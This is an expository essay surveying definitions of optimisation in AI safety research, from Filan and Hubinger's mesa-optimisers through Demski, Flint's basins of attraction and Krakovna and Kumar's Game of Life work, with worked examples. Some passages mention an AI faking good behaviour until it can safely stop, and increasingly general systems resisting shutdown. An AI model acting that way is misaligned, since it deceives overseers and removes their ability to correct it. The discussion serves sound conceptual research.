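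One reader proposed calling the liver only *downstream* from an optimiser, meaning that an optimiser produced it. The reply was that this would make the earth's crust downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer hotels without the crust. Another suggestion was that the liver is better called a health optimiser, because it affects income only through health. But the same reasoning can continue past health to the liver's exact physical effects, and everything is a perfect optimiser of its own exact effects, so the reader who made the suggestion also wanted a penalty for complicated objectives.

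Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms. Both this cap and an ordinary one keep the water in, but the superintelligent one would stay on the bottle in a far wider range of circumstances, including deliberate attempts to remove it. Flint's 2020 definition deals with both of Filan's examples in a similar way, because it depends on whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance.

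Filan's remedy was to examine the algorithm that a physical system implements. He considered gradient ascent an optimisation algorithm because he could tell that each step improves its objective a little. But he offered no definition and said he didn't know what a better theory would be.

One commenter denied that any mechanical fact makes something an optimiser, and argued that people see optimisers where they don't understand the workings. Bubbles in boiling water seem to be born, grow, split and die, but nobody who knows the physics thinks of them as alive. The reply was that a person can fully understand a program that runs UCB, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and it still seems to be an optimisation algorithm.

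The definition also misses some real optimisation, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Philosophers use Frankfurt cases against the idea that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In a typical case, Alice decides to kill Bob and does so, unaware that somebody would have forced her to do it if she had hesitated. She seems responsible, though Bob would have died anyway. Similarly, a thermostat might keep a room at 20 degrees while a second one is ready to take over if it fails. The room would have been just as warm without the first thermostat, so the definition implies that it did no optimisation, even though it alone controlled the temperature.

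### Optimisers defined by their mechanism

A definition of the kind Filan wanted appeared the following year. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally using an explicitly represented objective, so whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs rather than on its effects on the world. Altair sets this definition aside.

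The bottle cap is not an optimiser because it runs no algorithm. Its designer was the optimiser, having searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system optimises *for* from what it was optimised to do. Every AI system has a purpose in the second sense. For example, training gives an image classifier a low error rate, but the classifier does not usually search for anything itself.

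The training algorithm does count as an optimiser, since it searches possible settings of the network for those with a low error. A planning algorithm also counts. If training produces a network that itself predicts the results of several plans and picks the best, there are two optimisers, which the paper calls the *base optimiser* (the training algorithm) and the *mesa-optimiser* (the network). Filan's accident can then happen if the two have different objectives.

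Like Shah, Hubinger and colleagues accept that any behaviour, even a brick's, fits some objective. They think this is neither interesting nor useful, and prefer to ask which objective, if any, the system is using.

Hubinger defended this approach in an interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Two networks may behave identically in training but very differently in a new situation if one searches for plans that serve an objective and the other follows rules of thumb. The same is true if both networks search but have different objectives. For example, if every training maze has a green arrow at its exit, a network that searches for a route to the arrow and one that searches for a route to the exit will move through the mazes in the same way. They will take different routes in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle.

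Filan objected that training mostly selects for behaviour, and that people know little about what happens inside neural networks, so a behavioural definition might be easier to work with. Hubinger agreed that training focuses on behaviour. But when several networks behave equally well, which one training produces depends on the kinds of internal structure it favours. Researchers therefore have to know what an optimiser looks like inside to estimate how often training will produce one.

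The definition excludes much more than bottle caps and balls in valleys. None of the four rules on the eight cells involves a search, so even SLOPE does not qualify. A small computer could instead store a value for each cell, look up the values of the neighbouring cells at each step, and move the marker to the better one. If the stored values rise from left to right, the marker moves exactly as it does under SLOPE, but the computer qualifies as an optimiser because it searches.

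Evolution is a more awkward case for Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. It selects among a huge number of organisms, but nothing in nature contains an explicit function that scores them for fitness, so a strict reading excludes it. Yet Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as a base optimiser that produced human brains as mesa-optimisers, though they offer this as an analogy and warn that it won't survive close scrutiny. They don't count plants as optimisers, because plants carry out rules that evolution selected and aren't "trying" to achieve anything.

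In a footnote they explain that their real concern is a system that pushes the world towards some coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to produce such an objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The definition is therefore a reasonable working assumption for studying what training produces, but a weak basis for deciding what optimisation is in general.

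### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, responded that people use "optimiser" for two kinds of process and often confuse them. In *selection*, a process produces a candidate, evaluates it, and tries again. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that might try many combinations of weights for a neural network. The algorithm can try any candidate at any time, an early attempt doesn't change how good a later one is, and only the final choice matters.

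In *control*, a process steers a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its flight. Each adjustment affects both the result and which adjustments remain possible. The missile flies only once, so it cannot compare its complete flight with the others it could have made.

The distinction between selection and control helps explain why the reference distribution caused so much trouble. A selection process comes with a set of candidates and an objective, so anyone can compare its result with a random candidate. A missile's target is small only compared with the places the missile did not go, and somebody has to decide which of those were real possibilities and may also have to infer what the missile is aiming at. Demski thinks better formulae could fix the problems that Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had listed for Yudkowsky's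 measure, but he considers the confusion of selection with control a fault in the concept itself.

Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimisation, but Demski isn't convinced. He agrees that bottle caps are no cause for worry, since they have no meaningful sensors or means of acting. But a thermostat senses that a room is too cold and corrects it. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, achieving complicated goals in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may even have a simple model of where its target is and still calculate its course from a formula without searching, though Demski is not sure how real missiles work.

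A chess program searches through many possible moves before it makes one, but in the game it is a controller because it can't take a move back. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents before they can search like this. A trained network that steers powerfully without searching might therefore be badly misaligned, and the internal-search definition would miss it. He expects such a network to be dangerous in a different way from a system that searches, because it would not explicitly plan to fake good behaviour until it could safely stop.

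The chess program also shows how one process can contain the other. Its search finds the move that looks best in its model of the game, but the real game determines whether the move was good. Natural selection, which Demski counts as a clear case of selection, has produced many controllers. A clever search algorithm also has to control its own search, because testing each candidate takes time it can't recover.

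Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact and found exceptions to each. Perfect feedback doesn't separate the two, because many training algorithms select using noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A process can also leave later options unchanged without being selection. A gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines faces the same machines every time, but wins or loses real money on every pull, and Demski calls that control.

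He came closest by distinguishing between caring only about the final result and caring about every result along the way. Evolution is the exception, since it is selection but seems to fit the second description better. He ended up "somewhat confused", and considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system, from inside and from outside, rather than two kinds of system. He also thought someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives a very low score to bottle caps and a high one to systems that keep correcting themselves, whether or not they search.

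## Flint's basin-of-attraction definition (2020)

Yudkowsky measures how improbable an outcome is once it has happened. Flint instead looks at where a system goes from many different starting points, and at whether it still gets there after somebody interferes with it. In *The ground of optimization*, an optimising system has:

- *A basin of attraction*, the set of states it can start from.
- *A target set*, which is smaller than the basin.
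- *A tendency* to move towards the target set from every state in the basin.
- *Resistance to perturbations*. If something disturbs the system on the way, it carries on towards the same target set.

The system only has to move towards some member of the target set, and a disturbance may change which one. A sapling that loses a few branches will grow into a differently shaped tree, but the target set contains full-grown trees of every shape.

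Flint points out that this is very close to a dynamical system with one or more attractors, where the target set is the attractor. He also stresses that every basin has an edge. A ball placed outside a valley rolls somewhere else, and the building crew in the sealed chamber will not finish the house if somebody scrambles the crew's atoms. Flint calls crossing this edge death, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth crossing the edge of its own basin.

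The definition does not specify what moving "towards" a set means. It could mean reaching the set or only getting closer to it, which requires a measure of distance. In exact arithmetic, gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to √2 but never reaches it. Flint notes that someone who works to make money has no highest bank balance to reach. In a system with finitely many states, the natural reading is that the system reaches the set and stays there.

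### Why the whole system counts

Flint treats a robot, the vase it is moving and the room as one system and looks only at how that system behaves, whereas most people would say that the robot optimises the vase's position. His definition therefore doesn't require identifying the part that does the optimising, and it can cover systems that have no such part.

Flint took this approach from Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency, which studies agents made of the same materials as the world around them. A theory that treats the agent as outside the world, affecting it only through actions, has trouble describing an agent that examines and improves its own thinking. Flint hopes to avoid this problem by not starting from the notion of an optimiser.

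The same principle determines what counts as a state. For a computer running gradient descent, Flint counts the arrangement of all the computer's atoms as the state, rather than just the current estimate, because a description without the processor would leave out what changes the estimate. The target set contains the arrangements in which the right answer is in memory, and the basin contains those in which a "viable" computer is running the algorithm.

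Flint repeatedly uses words like "viable" in his examples, requiring both the tree and the builders to be viable. These words mean little more than that the system still works, so saying that the system reaches its target from every such state adds little information. This problem isn't fatal, because one can define the basin as all the states that lead to the target. But then the system moves to the target from anywhere in its basin by definition, so the important question is how much larger the basin is than the target.

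A complete, closed system is also subject to the second law of thermodynamics. If the chamber around the builders stays sealed for long enough, the power runs out, the house decays and everything ends up as a uniform gas. Strictly speaking, then, no closed system moves to its target and stays there. Flint does not find this very worrying, since people describe thermostats without mentioning the heat death of the universe. He suggests that the definition could either assume an outside source of power or require the tendency to last only until some time T.

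### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes three ways in which optimising systems differ. One is *robustness*, which is the number of dimensions along which somebody can disturb the system without stopping it, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. A self-driving car can recover if somebody moves it to another part of the road, but probably not if somebody changes critical code in its computer's memory.

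*Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into an engine that optimises and an object that the engine acts on. The robot and the vase divide cleanly. Flint expects such systems to withstand many changes to the object but few to the engine. For example, the robot can find a vase that has moved but may stop working if a wire breaks. One reader thought this was a useful heuristic but not a reliable way to identify the engine, because a well-built AI might keep working after losing one of its servers.

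*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the vase to another place. A change that small generally won't make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. The tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic edit in all of its cells.

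Flint's comparison of a ball in a valley with and without a robot involves all three. On its own, the ball reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if somebody changes its position or speed on the way, but not if somebody turns it into a cube or builds a barrier across the slope. When Flint adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the target set is still the states with the ball at the bottom, but the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint concludes that the system with the robot is more robust and therefore optimises more strongly. He imagines a series of systems between the two, so that whether a system optimises becomes a matter of degree.

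The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Almost no microscopic change can stop a ball from rolling downhill, but flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. Another small change might reverse the sign of a calculation, making the robot carry the ball to the highest point it could find. Flint thinks this second kind of change may lead to something like the concept of an agent, because a person who can make such changes can choose the target the system moves towards.

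This makes it hard to say which system is more robust overall. The robot helps the ball get past barriers but adds thousands of components that can fail, and Flint gives no rule for weighing one against the other. His verdict seems right if the likely disturbances are obstacles in the valley, but not if the likely disturbance is a burst of radiation that corrupts computer memory, since the robot might then carry the ball uphill.

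### Where the square-root program ends up

The square-root program is simple enough that anyone can work out its basin exactly. It minimises (x² − 2)², whose slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step it subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the current estimate. The new estimate is therefore

x − 0.004x(x² − 2) = x × [1 − 0.004(x² − 2)].

Everything depends on the number in square brackets. It equals 1 when x² is 2, so an estimate of √2 stays where it is.

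If someone overwrites the estimate with 5, the bracket becomes 0.908 and the next estimate is 4.54, then 4.20 and 3.94. After about 260 steps the estimate is within 0.01 of √2 again. Flint adds that the final answer will match an undisturbed run's to the last bit if the program has time to converge fully. His code stops a little before that, when the size of the slope falls below 10⁻⁸. A run that starts at 1 stops just below √2 and a run overwritten with 5 stops just above it, so the two answers differ by about a billionth.

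The program recovers if its estimate is changed, but it can fail if the step size in its memory is overwritten. With any step size above 0.125, the estimate can no longer settle on √2, because each correction overshoots by more than the previous error. Overwriting the function's value has no effect, because the program calculates that value at each step but never uses it.

Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent. The formula shows that negative starts are not the only exceptions.

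| Starting estimate | Estimates that follow | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008, … | √2 |
| −5 | −4.54, −4.20, … | −√2 |
| 18 | −5.18, −4.67, … | −√2 |
| 21.5 | −18.08, 5.42, … | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, … | Grows without limit |

The bracket is positive when x² is below 252, or x below about 15.87. From any start between 0 and 15.87, the first step gives a positive number no greater than 6.16, and every later step brings the estimate closer to √2 without passing it. All these starts therefore lead to √2, and their negatives lead to −√2.

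When x is above 15.87, the bracket is negative, so the estimate changes sign. For starting points between 15.87 and about 22.4 (where x² = 502), the estimate shrinks in size at each step until it falls below 15.87, then settles on one of the two roots. It settles on −√2 after an odd number of sign changes and on √2 after an even number. Starting points between 15.87 and about 21.00 lead to one sign change, those between 21.00 and about 22.12 lead to two, and the bands after that get narrower and narrower. Above 22.4, the estimate grows in size at each step until the numbers become too big to store and the program fails. The function is flat at exactly 0, so a program that starts there stops immediately and gives 0 as the square root of two.

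The program is still an optimising system, because the interval from 0 to 15.87 is already far larger than the single point √2. But Flint's measure of robustness is harder to apply, because the basin of √2 comes in separate pieces. The program recovers if somebody changes its estimate from 1 to 21.5 but not if somebody makes the smaller change from 1 to 18, so there is no single size of disturbance below which it always recovers and above which it never does.

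The basin also depends on the step size. If the step size is s, the estimates diverge when x² is greater than 2 + 1/(2s), so a step of 0.0001 moves the edge from 22.4 to 70.7. Flint later says that gradient descent will certainly reach the lowest point of a convex function, one shaped like a single bowl, but with a fixed step this isn't true either. The same program would diverge on the convex function x⁴ from any start beyond about 22.4.

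The basin also depends on the target. If −√2 also counts as a correct answer, the basin contains almost every number between −22.4 and 22.4. The exceptions are 0 and the isolated starting points, such as √252, from which a later step lands exactly on 0.

### The tree, the satellite and other verdicts

Flint applies the definition to a tree by imagining a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil, air and one tree. The basin contains every state with a viable tree in it, from a seed upwards, and the target set contains the states in which the tree has reached its full size. The tree is an optimising system because it continues towards that target if somebody moves the soil, strips some leaves or even cuts it down at the base, after which it can sprout a new trunk.

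Flint considers two candidates for the part that does the optimising and rejects both. Natural selection explains how such a tree came to exist, but it is not a physical part of the region and does not drive this tree's growth. DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy, damage to a few copies hardly matters, and a strand of DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell.

Flint's definition compares the target with the basin, but in his tree example he calls the set of full-grown trees tiny compared with all the ways of arranging the same atoms. Most of those arrangements are a haze of gas, which is not in the basin because no tree will grow from it. Besides full-grown trees, the basin contains states with a seed or a smaller tree, so it is certainly larger than the target, but Flint gives no reason to think that it is much larger.

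Flint argues that the billiard balls are not an optimising system because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. This is a good reason not to name the final arrangement as the target afterwards, but his further claim that the table has no target set at all, and no dimension along which it is robust, is too strong. The state of the table includes the balls' speeds, and friction brings the balls to rest from any starting speeds, even if somebody nudges one of them on the way. The set of states in which all the balls are at rest is much smaller than the set in which they are moving or at rest, so by Flint's own definition the table is an optimising system for stillness, though not for any particular arrangement.

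Unlike with the billiard balls, a small push has only a small effect on a *satellite*, but the satellite stays in its new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. Flint therefore says that it is not an optimising system. Later in *The ground of optimization* he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, and counts the loop as a target set. His earlier verdict is right for an idealised orbit, which does not draw in nearby trajectories as a limit cycle must. One reader's colleague noted that air resistance slowly brings a real satellite down, so it is an optimising system with wreckage on the ground as its target, and that a satellite with thrusters may be one with its intended orbit as the target.

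Flint concludes that a bottle of water with a *bottle cap* is not an optimising system. He takes the states with all the water in the bottle as both basin and target, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in. He acknowledges that these are really the same reason. The reader's colleague objected that he had simply chosen a basin that gave the right verdict. She imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. The bottle would gradually collect all the water in the room, yet with Flint's choice of basin it would not count as optimising either. The objection is easy to answer if the basin must contain every state that leads to the target. The basin is then the inside of the bottle for the ordinary cap and the whole room for the one-way cap, and this difference comes from how the molecules behave.

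In Flint's account, a person trying to earn money and the economy together form an optimising system, and the person's liver is a necessary part of it. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver does the optimising, just as it would be a mistake to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimiser, just not of its owner's income. Flint's approach avoids the question of which part does the optimising, but Filan's question is about which goal to assign to a part, and anyone who wants to know what a component of an AI system is optimising for still needs an answer to it.

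The last case is the universe, which moves towards maximum disorder from any state. Flint says it is not an optimising system, or is at best an extremely weak one, because nearly all of its possible states are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. This conclusion depends on counting detailed arrangements of particles. One reader pointed out that if we instead count large-scale conditions, such as different distributions of temperature, a uniform bath of particles is one of a vast number, and the universe becomes an extremely powerful optimiser that takes almost forever to reach its target.

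### The marker under Flint's definition

To apply the definition to the eight cells, we can list the smallest sets of cells that the marker never leaves once inside, then find all the starting cells that lead to each set.

| Rule | Smallest sets the marker stays in | Cells that lead there | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Cell 8 | All eight | Yes |
| FROZEN | Each cell on its own | Only that cell | No |
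| LOOP | All eight cells together | All eight | No |
| WALL | Cells 1 to 4, and cells 5 to 8 | The same four cells | No |

Only SLOPE has a target smaller than its basin, so only SLOPE counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition. Most readers would want this result, and it doesn't require a utility function, a ranking or a reference distribution. The wall is no longer a problem, because nothing brings the marker back if somebody moves it to the other side.

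The marker has to stay in the target. If reaching it were enough, LOOP would be an optimising system for cell 8 and every other cell, because it visits all of them from any start.

FROZEN and LOOP both fail because neither rule ever sends two different cells to the same one. Under such a rule the marker always returns to its starting cell, so it cannot enter a set of cells from outside and stay there. The basin is therefore no larger than the target. On a finite set of states, a deterministic system can be optimising in Flint's sense only if its rule sends at least two states to the same one.

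Unlike utility maximisation, the definition also excludes the version of FROZEN whose state includes a record of the starting cell. If somebody moves the marker from cell 3 to cell 5 without changing the record, the marker stays on cell 5 while the recorded start is still cell 3, so FROZEN does not return to the target "finish where you began".

SLOPE has neither duality nor retargetability, because the marker is the only thing in the system that can change. The small computer that moves a marker by looking up stored values has duality, because the computer is the engine and the marker is the object. It is also retargetable, because reversing the order of the stored values makes the marker go to cell 1 instead of cell 8.

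### How much smaller must the target be?

*The ground of optimization* gives slightly different versions of its definition. In the introduction, the target set has to be "small" and the basin "broad". In the main definition, the basin only has to be larger than the target set. The conclusion describes a narrow target set in a broader basin. The reader's colleague thought such differences might matter, and noted that none of the versions specifies how large the basin should be relative to the target set.

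If LOOP had a ninth cell, from which the marker moved to cell 1 and to which it never returned, the target set would be the eight cells of the loop and the basin would be all nine cells. By the main definition this would be an optimising system, even though the marker does little except go round the loop. The version in the introduction would probably exclude it, because eight cells out of nine is not a small set. Flint does not say whether four out of nine would be small enough.

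Flint's remark that the universe might be an "extremely weak" optimising system suggests an answer, which is to let the relative size of the two sets determine the strength of the optimisation. He never includes this among his measures, and robustness measures something else. Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives SLOPE 3 bits and the nine-cell LOOP only 0.17. But this is Yudkowsky's formula with equal probabilities for all the states in the basin, and it again raises the question of how to count states.

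### What the perturbation clause adds

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the essay, argued that its clause about perturbations is redundant. A perturbation just puts the system in another state. If that state is in the basin, the system moves towards the target, because by definition it does so from every state in the basin. For example, if somebody moves SLOPE's marker from cell 6 back to cell 2, the marker goes on to cell 8 as it would have if it had started on cell 2. The definition does not specify what happens from states outside the basin.

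Kosoy's argument is correct for a single disturbance in a system whose present state determines what it does next. For repeated disturbances, the clause would add a requirement, but one that is too strict. If somebody pushes the marker back one cell after every step, SLOPE never reaches cell 8, and hardly any system could pass a test that allowed such interference.

The clause still helps explain why the size of the basin matters. A disturbance could move the system to any state in the basin without stopping it from reaching the target, so a large basin and a robust system are much the same thing. This also explains why Flint needs to include the whole system. A barrier across the valley changes the ball's surroundings, and this counts as a move to another state only if the state includes the shape of the valley.

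Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap and the billiard balls' final arrangement, but not simple attractors. The ball in the valley and SLOPE both qualify. One reader gave the example of a metal bar that is hotter at one end. Its temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution, and does so again if someone heats one spot. Even the capped bottle qualifies under a different description, since its water settles at the bottom after someone shakes it.

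Flint accepts such cases and uses degrees of robustness to separate them from the ones that matter. This works for the ball with and without a robot, but the metal bar is a problem. Heat will still spread evenly through the bar after someone cuts out a small piece, whereas removing an equally small piece from a computer may stop an AI system completely. The bar is therefore more robust by this test, although the reader who suggested the example thought the AI system was a much more interesting optimiser.

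## Objections to the basin definition and a formal version in the Game of Life (2020 to 2021)

The metal bar suggests that Flint's definition includes too much. In the comments on *The ground of optimization*, one reader argued that the definition also leaves something out, because it requires a system to move towards its target over time, and finding the lowest point of a function doesn't inherently involve time. The reader's example was a program that minimises a convex function by deriving a formula for the slope and solving for where it is zero. For (x − 3)², the slope is 2(x − 3), so the minimum is at x = 3. The program seems to be an optimiser, even though it never starts with a guess and improves it.

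A commenter called newstorkcity replied that the definition does cover this program if the state includes the computer's memory. Before the program runs, the memory location for the answer contains arbitrary data, and afterwards it contains 3. The basin is the set of all possible contents of that location, and the target is the one correct value. The objector answered that this argument applies to any deterministic program that outputs anything, and asked whether every program was therefore an optimiser. In reply, newstorkcity largely agreed, and added that a program with a fixed output is, if anything, more optimised than one that approaches its answer gradually, because it gets there sooner. The objector still thought that the one-step solver was an optimiser in a much stronger sense than a random program, and that a definition should explain why.

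newstorkcity also suggested letting the program read its function from memory, but this doesn't provide the explanation. The target then consists of every function paired with its lowest point. But a program that counts the symbols in the function's formula has a target of the same size, every function paired with its symbol count. Comparing the target with the basin can't distinguish minimising from counting unless someone specifies the right pairs beforehand, which is the arbitrary-target problem again. The reply also conflicts with Flint's claim that a neural network that identifies faces is an AI system but not an optimising system, since such a network also overwrites arbitrary memory with an answer.

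Another reader pointed out that a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0 appears to optimise more strongly the more bits the variable has. Setting a 64-bit variable to 0 would count as 64 bits of optimisation and setting an 8-bit one as only 8, though neither task seems harder than the other.

The objector also saw a possible consequence for AI safety. A program that solves quadratic equations may find a square root by successive approximation and then put it into the quadratic formula. The square-root step, which visibly converges, solves a smaller problem than the whole program does. If an AI system works like this, making sure that its converging parts have acceptable targets may not be enough to make the whole system safe.

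### Agents that have to learn

Kosoy also objected to Flint's definition as a starting point for thinking about AI. In her view, agency is optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Suppose a prize is on cell 8 in some worlds and on cell 1 in others. SLOPE moves the marker to cell 8 in all of them, but an agent would have to find out where the prize was.

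Kosoy argues that a theory of dangerous optimisation that doesn't require learning would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection. It would also have to include runaway global warming and the collapse of a false vacuum, a hypothetical disaster in which a bubble of more stable vacuum expands through space. These risks need very different solutions from AI risks. She also asks for an example of an optimising AI system that isn't an agent. Flint says that such systems exist, but his detailed example of an optimising system that isn't an agent is a tree.

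Flint had already conceded part of this. One reader, crediting the example to Ramana Kumar, asked whether putting a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy would make the galaxy a system that optimises for a really big black hole. Flint said it would, and that his definition was therefore not yet a very good account of agency.

The definition can express Kosoy's requirement, though, because Flint's states describe the whole system. The state can include where the prize is, the target can be "the marker is on the prize", and the basin can include both kinds of world. SLOPE then fails from half the starting states, while a system that reads a sign showing where the prize is can succeed from all of them. But the definition doesn't require the basin to contain such variety, so the bacteria still qualify.

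Rohin Shah assessed Flint's definition more favourably in his newsletter in June 2020. He had argued earlier that a definition of optimisation must account for generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations not yet observed. He thought Flint's definition did this because its main test is whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance. Shah acknowledged that the definition relies on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened, but he thought it significantly better than any previous attempt.

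In the comments, Shah used Flint's terms to define a *task* as an environment together with a target set. An object *solves* the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimising system for that target. The object's *performance* depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how robust it is to perturbations. The *generality* of its intelligence depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are, and how well it performs on them. In these terms, the argument for AI risk is that increasingly general systems will also withstand more perturbations, possibly including people's attempts to turn them off.

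Generality helps distinguish an AI system from a bacterium or a vacuum bubble, but Shah restricted tasks to "interesting" ones, such as building a chair, without defining the word. He also noticed that accounting software solves a task by his definition, since a person and the software together form an optimising system for correct accounts. He suggested requiring the system to cope with changes in the person's behaviour. Flint pointed out that a robot has to be told where to put a vase. Typing in a new location changes the robot's memory, so strictly speaking a different object solves each task. He proposed treating the agent as a function that takes a goal and returns an object. He added that the object should work in a reasonably broad range of environments, which is closer to what Kosoy wanted.

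### Targets without degrees

Kosoy also objects that a target set divides states into hits and misses, whereas a utility function distinguishes many degrees of success. Suppose a marker always stops on cell 7. Under Flint's definition, it belongs to an optimising system whose target is cell 7, and the definition does not reflect that the marker came within one cell of the right-hand end. Another reader gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible. A traveller with this goal will try to go faster whatever speed they reach, so they have no target set of states.

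This reader proposed replacing the target set with a utility function that the system robustly tends to increase. Flint feared that every system would then qualify, since some ranking of states can always be made to fit. Requiring the ranking to have a compact description might solve this, but that seemed "quite dicey" to him. The reader answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone takes the rock out, it stays out, so only a constant utility function fits, as with FROZEN. Flint accepted this and began to think that a definition using an ordering was possible. It would need a measure of the degree of optimisation that assigned zero to a constant function and a very low value to a preference for disorder, which every closed system would satisfy.

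Another objection was that requiring the basin to be larger than the target excludes systems that only keep things as they are. A highly capable AI might do all it could to keep a chess set in one position, but not try to restore the pieces once somebody disturbed them. Its basin and target would then be the same, like the bottle cap's. One possible answer is to narrow the target by also requiring that nobody is about to disturb the pieces. An AI that stops an intruder then moves the system into this smaller target, which a bottle cap can't do.

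### Agents and contexts on a grid

Several of these disputes depend on what counts as the state, the target or a perturbation, and Flint's physical examples allow many choices. Kumar and Victoria Krakovna tried to remove some of this freedom in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. It has no players, because the starting arrangement determines everything that follows (Wikipedia, *Conway's Game of Life*).

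Each cell on the infinite square grid is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are. Wolfram Science's *Game of Life* gives an equivalent rule that is quicker to apply by hand. Under this rule, a cell will be live at the next step if the three-by-three square centred on it contains exactly three live cells, or exactly four including the cell itself.

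Krakovna and Kumar chose this setting because nothing in it marks where an agent ends and its environment begins. They represent the agent as a *pattern* with finitely many live cells, and the environment as another pattern, called a *context*. To put an agent p into a context c, they copy p's live cells and a border one cell wide onto the board, replacing whatever c had there. They write the result as c(p). They can then ask what the same agent would do in different surroundings, a question that otherwise has no clear meaning in a deterministic world with no boundaries.

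They call a set of board states a *property*, and it plays the role of Flint's target set. The other definitions are:

- *Robustness.* A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if, for every context c in C, the board that starts as c(p) is in P at some later step or at the start.
- *Basin of attraction.* The basin for p and P is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P.
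- *Minimal property.* For a given p and C, this is the smallest property for which p is robust within C. It corresponds to the narrowest goal that the pattern appears to have in those contexts.

Robustness requires the board only to reach P, not to stay there, so by this criterion alone cell 8 would count as a target for LOOP. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* notes that the difference between reaching P and staying in it disappears if P also contains every state that follows from its members. For LOOP, adding those states changes "the marker is on cell 8" to "the marker is on any cell", which is not a target.

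Contexts also take the place of perturbations. Every disturbance is part of a starting state, rather than a change made to the board partway through. This follows the same logic as Kosoy's remark about perturbations. For example, the context may contain a *glider*, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid, on course to hit the agent after a certain number of steps. Krakovna and Kumar thought that some outside interventions probably can't be represented this way.

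They matched four of Flint's examples with patterns:

| Flint's example | Pattern in the Game of Life | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block, a two-by-two square of live cells | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater, a pattern that absorbs gliders and regains its shape | Yes |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater, a hypothetical pattern that seeks out others and absorbs them | Yes |

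The eater's target is a board containing only the eater. In an early version of the post, Krakovna and Kumar claimed that it reaches this target whenever spaceships (moving patterns) approach it. They narrowed the claim after a reader pointed out that it absorbs only gliders, and only along a particular diagonal. Most patterns are far more fragile than the eater. Another reader said that changing almost anything usually makes a pattern collapse into scattered debris, and that it was an open problem whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

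### A block and a stray cell

The block is simple enough to work through by hand. Left alone it never changes, because each of its four cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Let the agent be the block, the target a board with the block and nothing else, and the context a single live cell to its right, just beyond the border:

```
Start        Step 1       Step 2

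. . . .      . . . .      . # . .
# # . #      # # # .      # . # .
# # . .      # # # .      # . # .
. . . .      . . . .      . # . .
```

At the first step, the stray cell has no live neighbours and dies. But the two dead cells beside the block each have three live neighbours, two in the block and the stray cell, so they become live and form a rectangle of six cells with the block. At the second step, the middle two cells die because each has five live neighbours, while the four corner cells survive with three each. The dead cells above and below the middle become live. In the resulting ring, every live cell has two live neighbours and no dead cell has exactly three, so the ring lasts forever. The block never returns, so this context is outside the basin.

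If the stray cell starts one row higher, only one new cell appears beside the block at the first step, and after five steps the whole board is empty. A single stray cell ruins the block if it starts in any of sixteen places just beyond the border. If it starts anywhere else outside the border, it dies without affecting anything, and the board reaches the target in one step.

The basin therefore contains all but sixteen of the infinitely many contexts with a single live cell, while the target contains one state. By that comparison the block is an optimising system, despite how the table classifies it. Krakovna and Kumar discovered this problem after publication. They had listed the empty board as an optimising system because small groups of live cells on it die out. They then realised that such groups also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, which makes every finite pattern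 robust in the same way. In an added note, they called this result "not very interesting".

One reader accepted the result and proposed looking for *independent* optimising systems. If two planets 20 light-years from Earth are about to collide whatever people on Earth do, the universe as a whole moves towards that collision, but the explanation doesn't need to include people. Similarly, the distant stray cell dies whether or not there is a block on the board, whereas a glider heading for an eater would keep going if the eater weren't there. This separates the eater from the block, but only by comparing what happens with and without the pattern, the kind of comparison that Filan had criticised.

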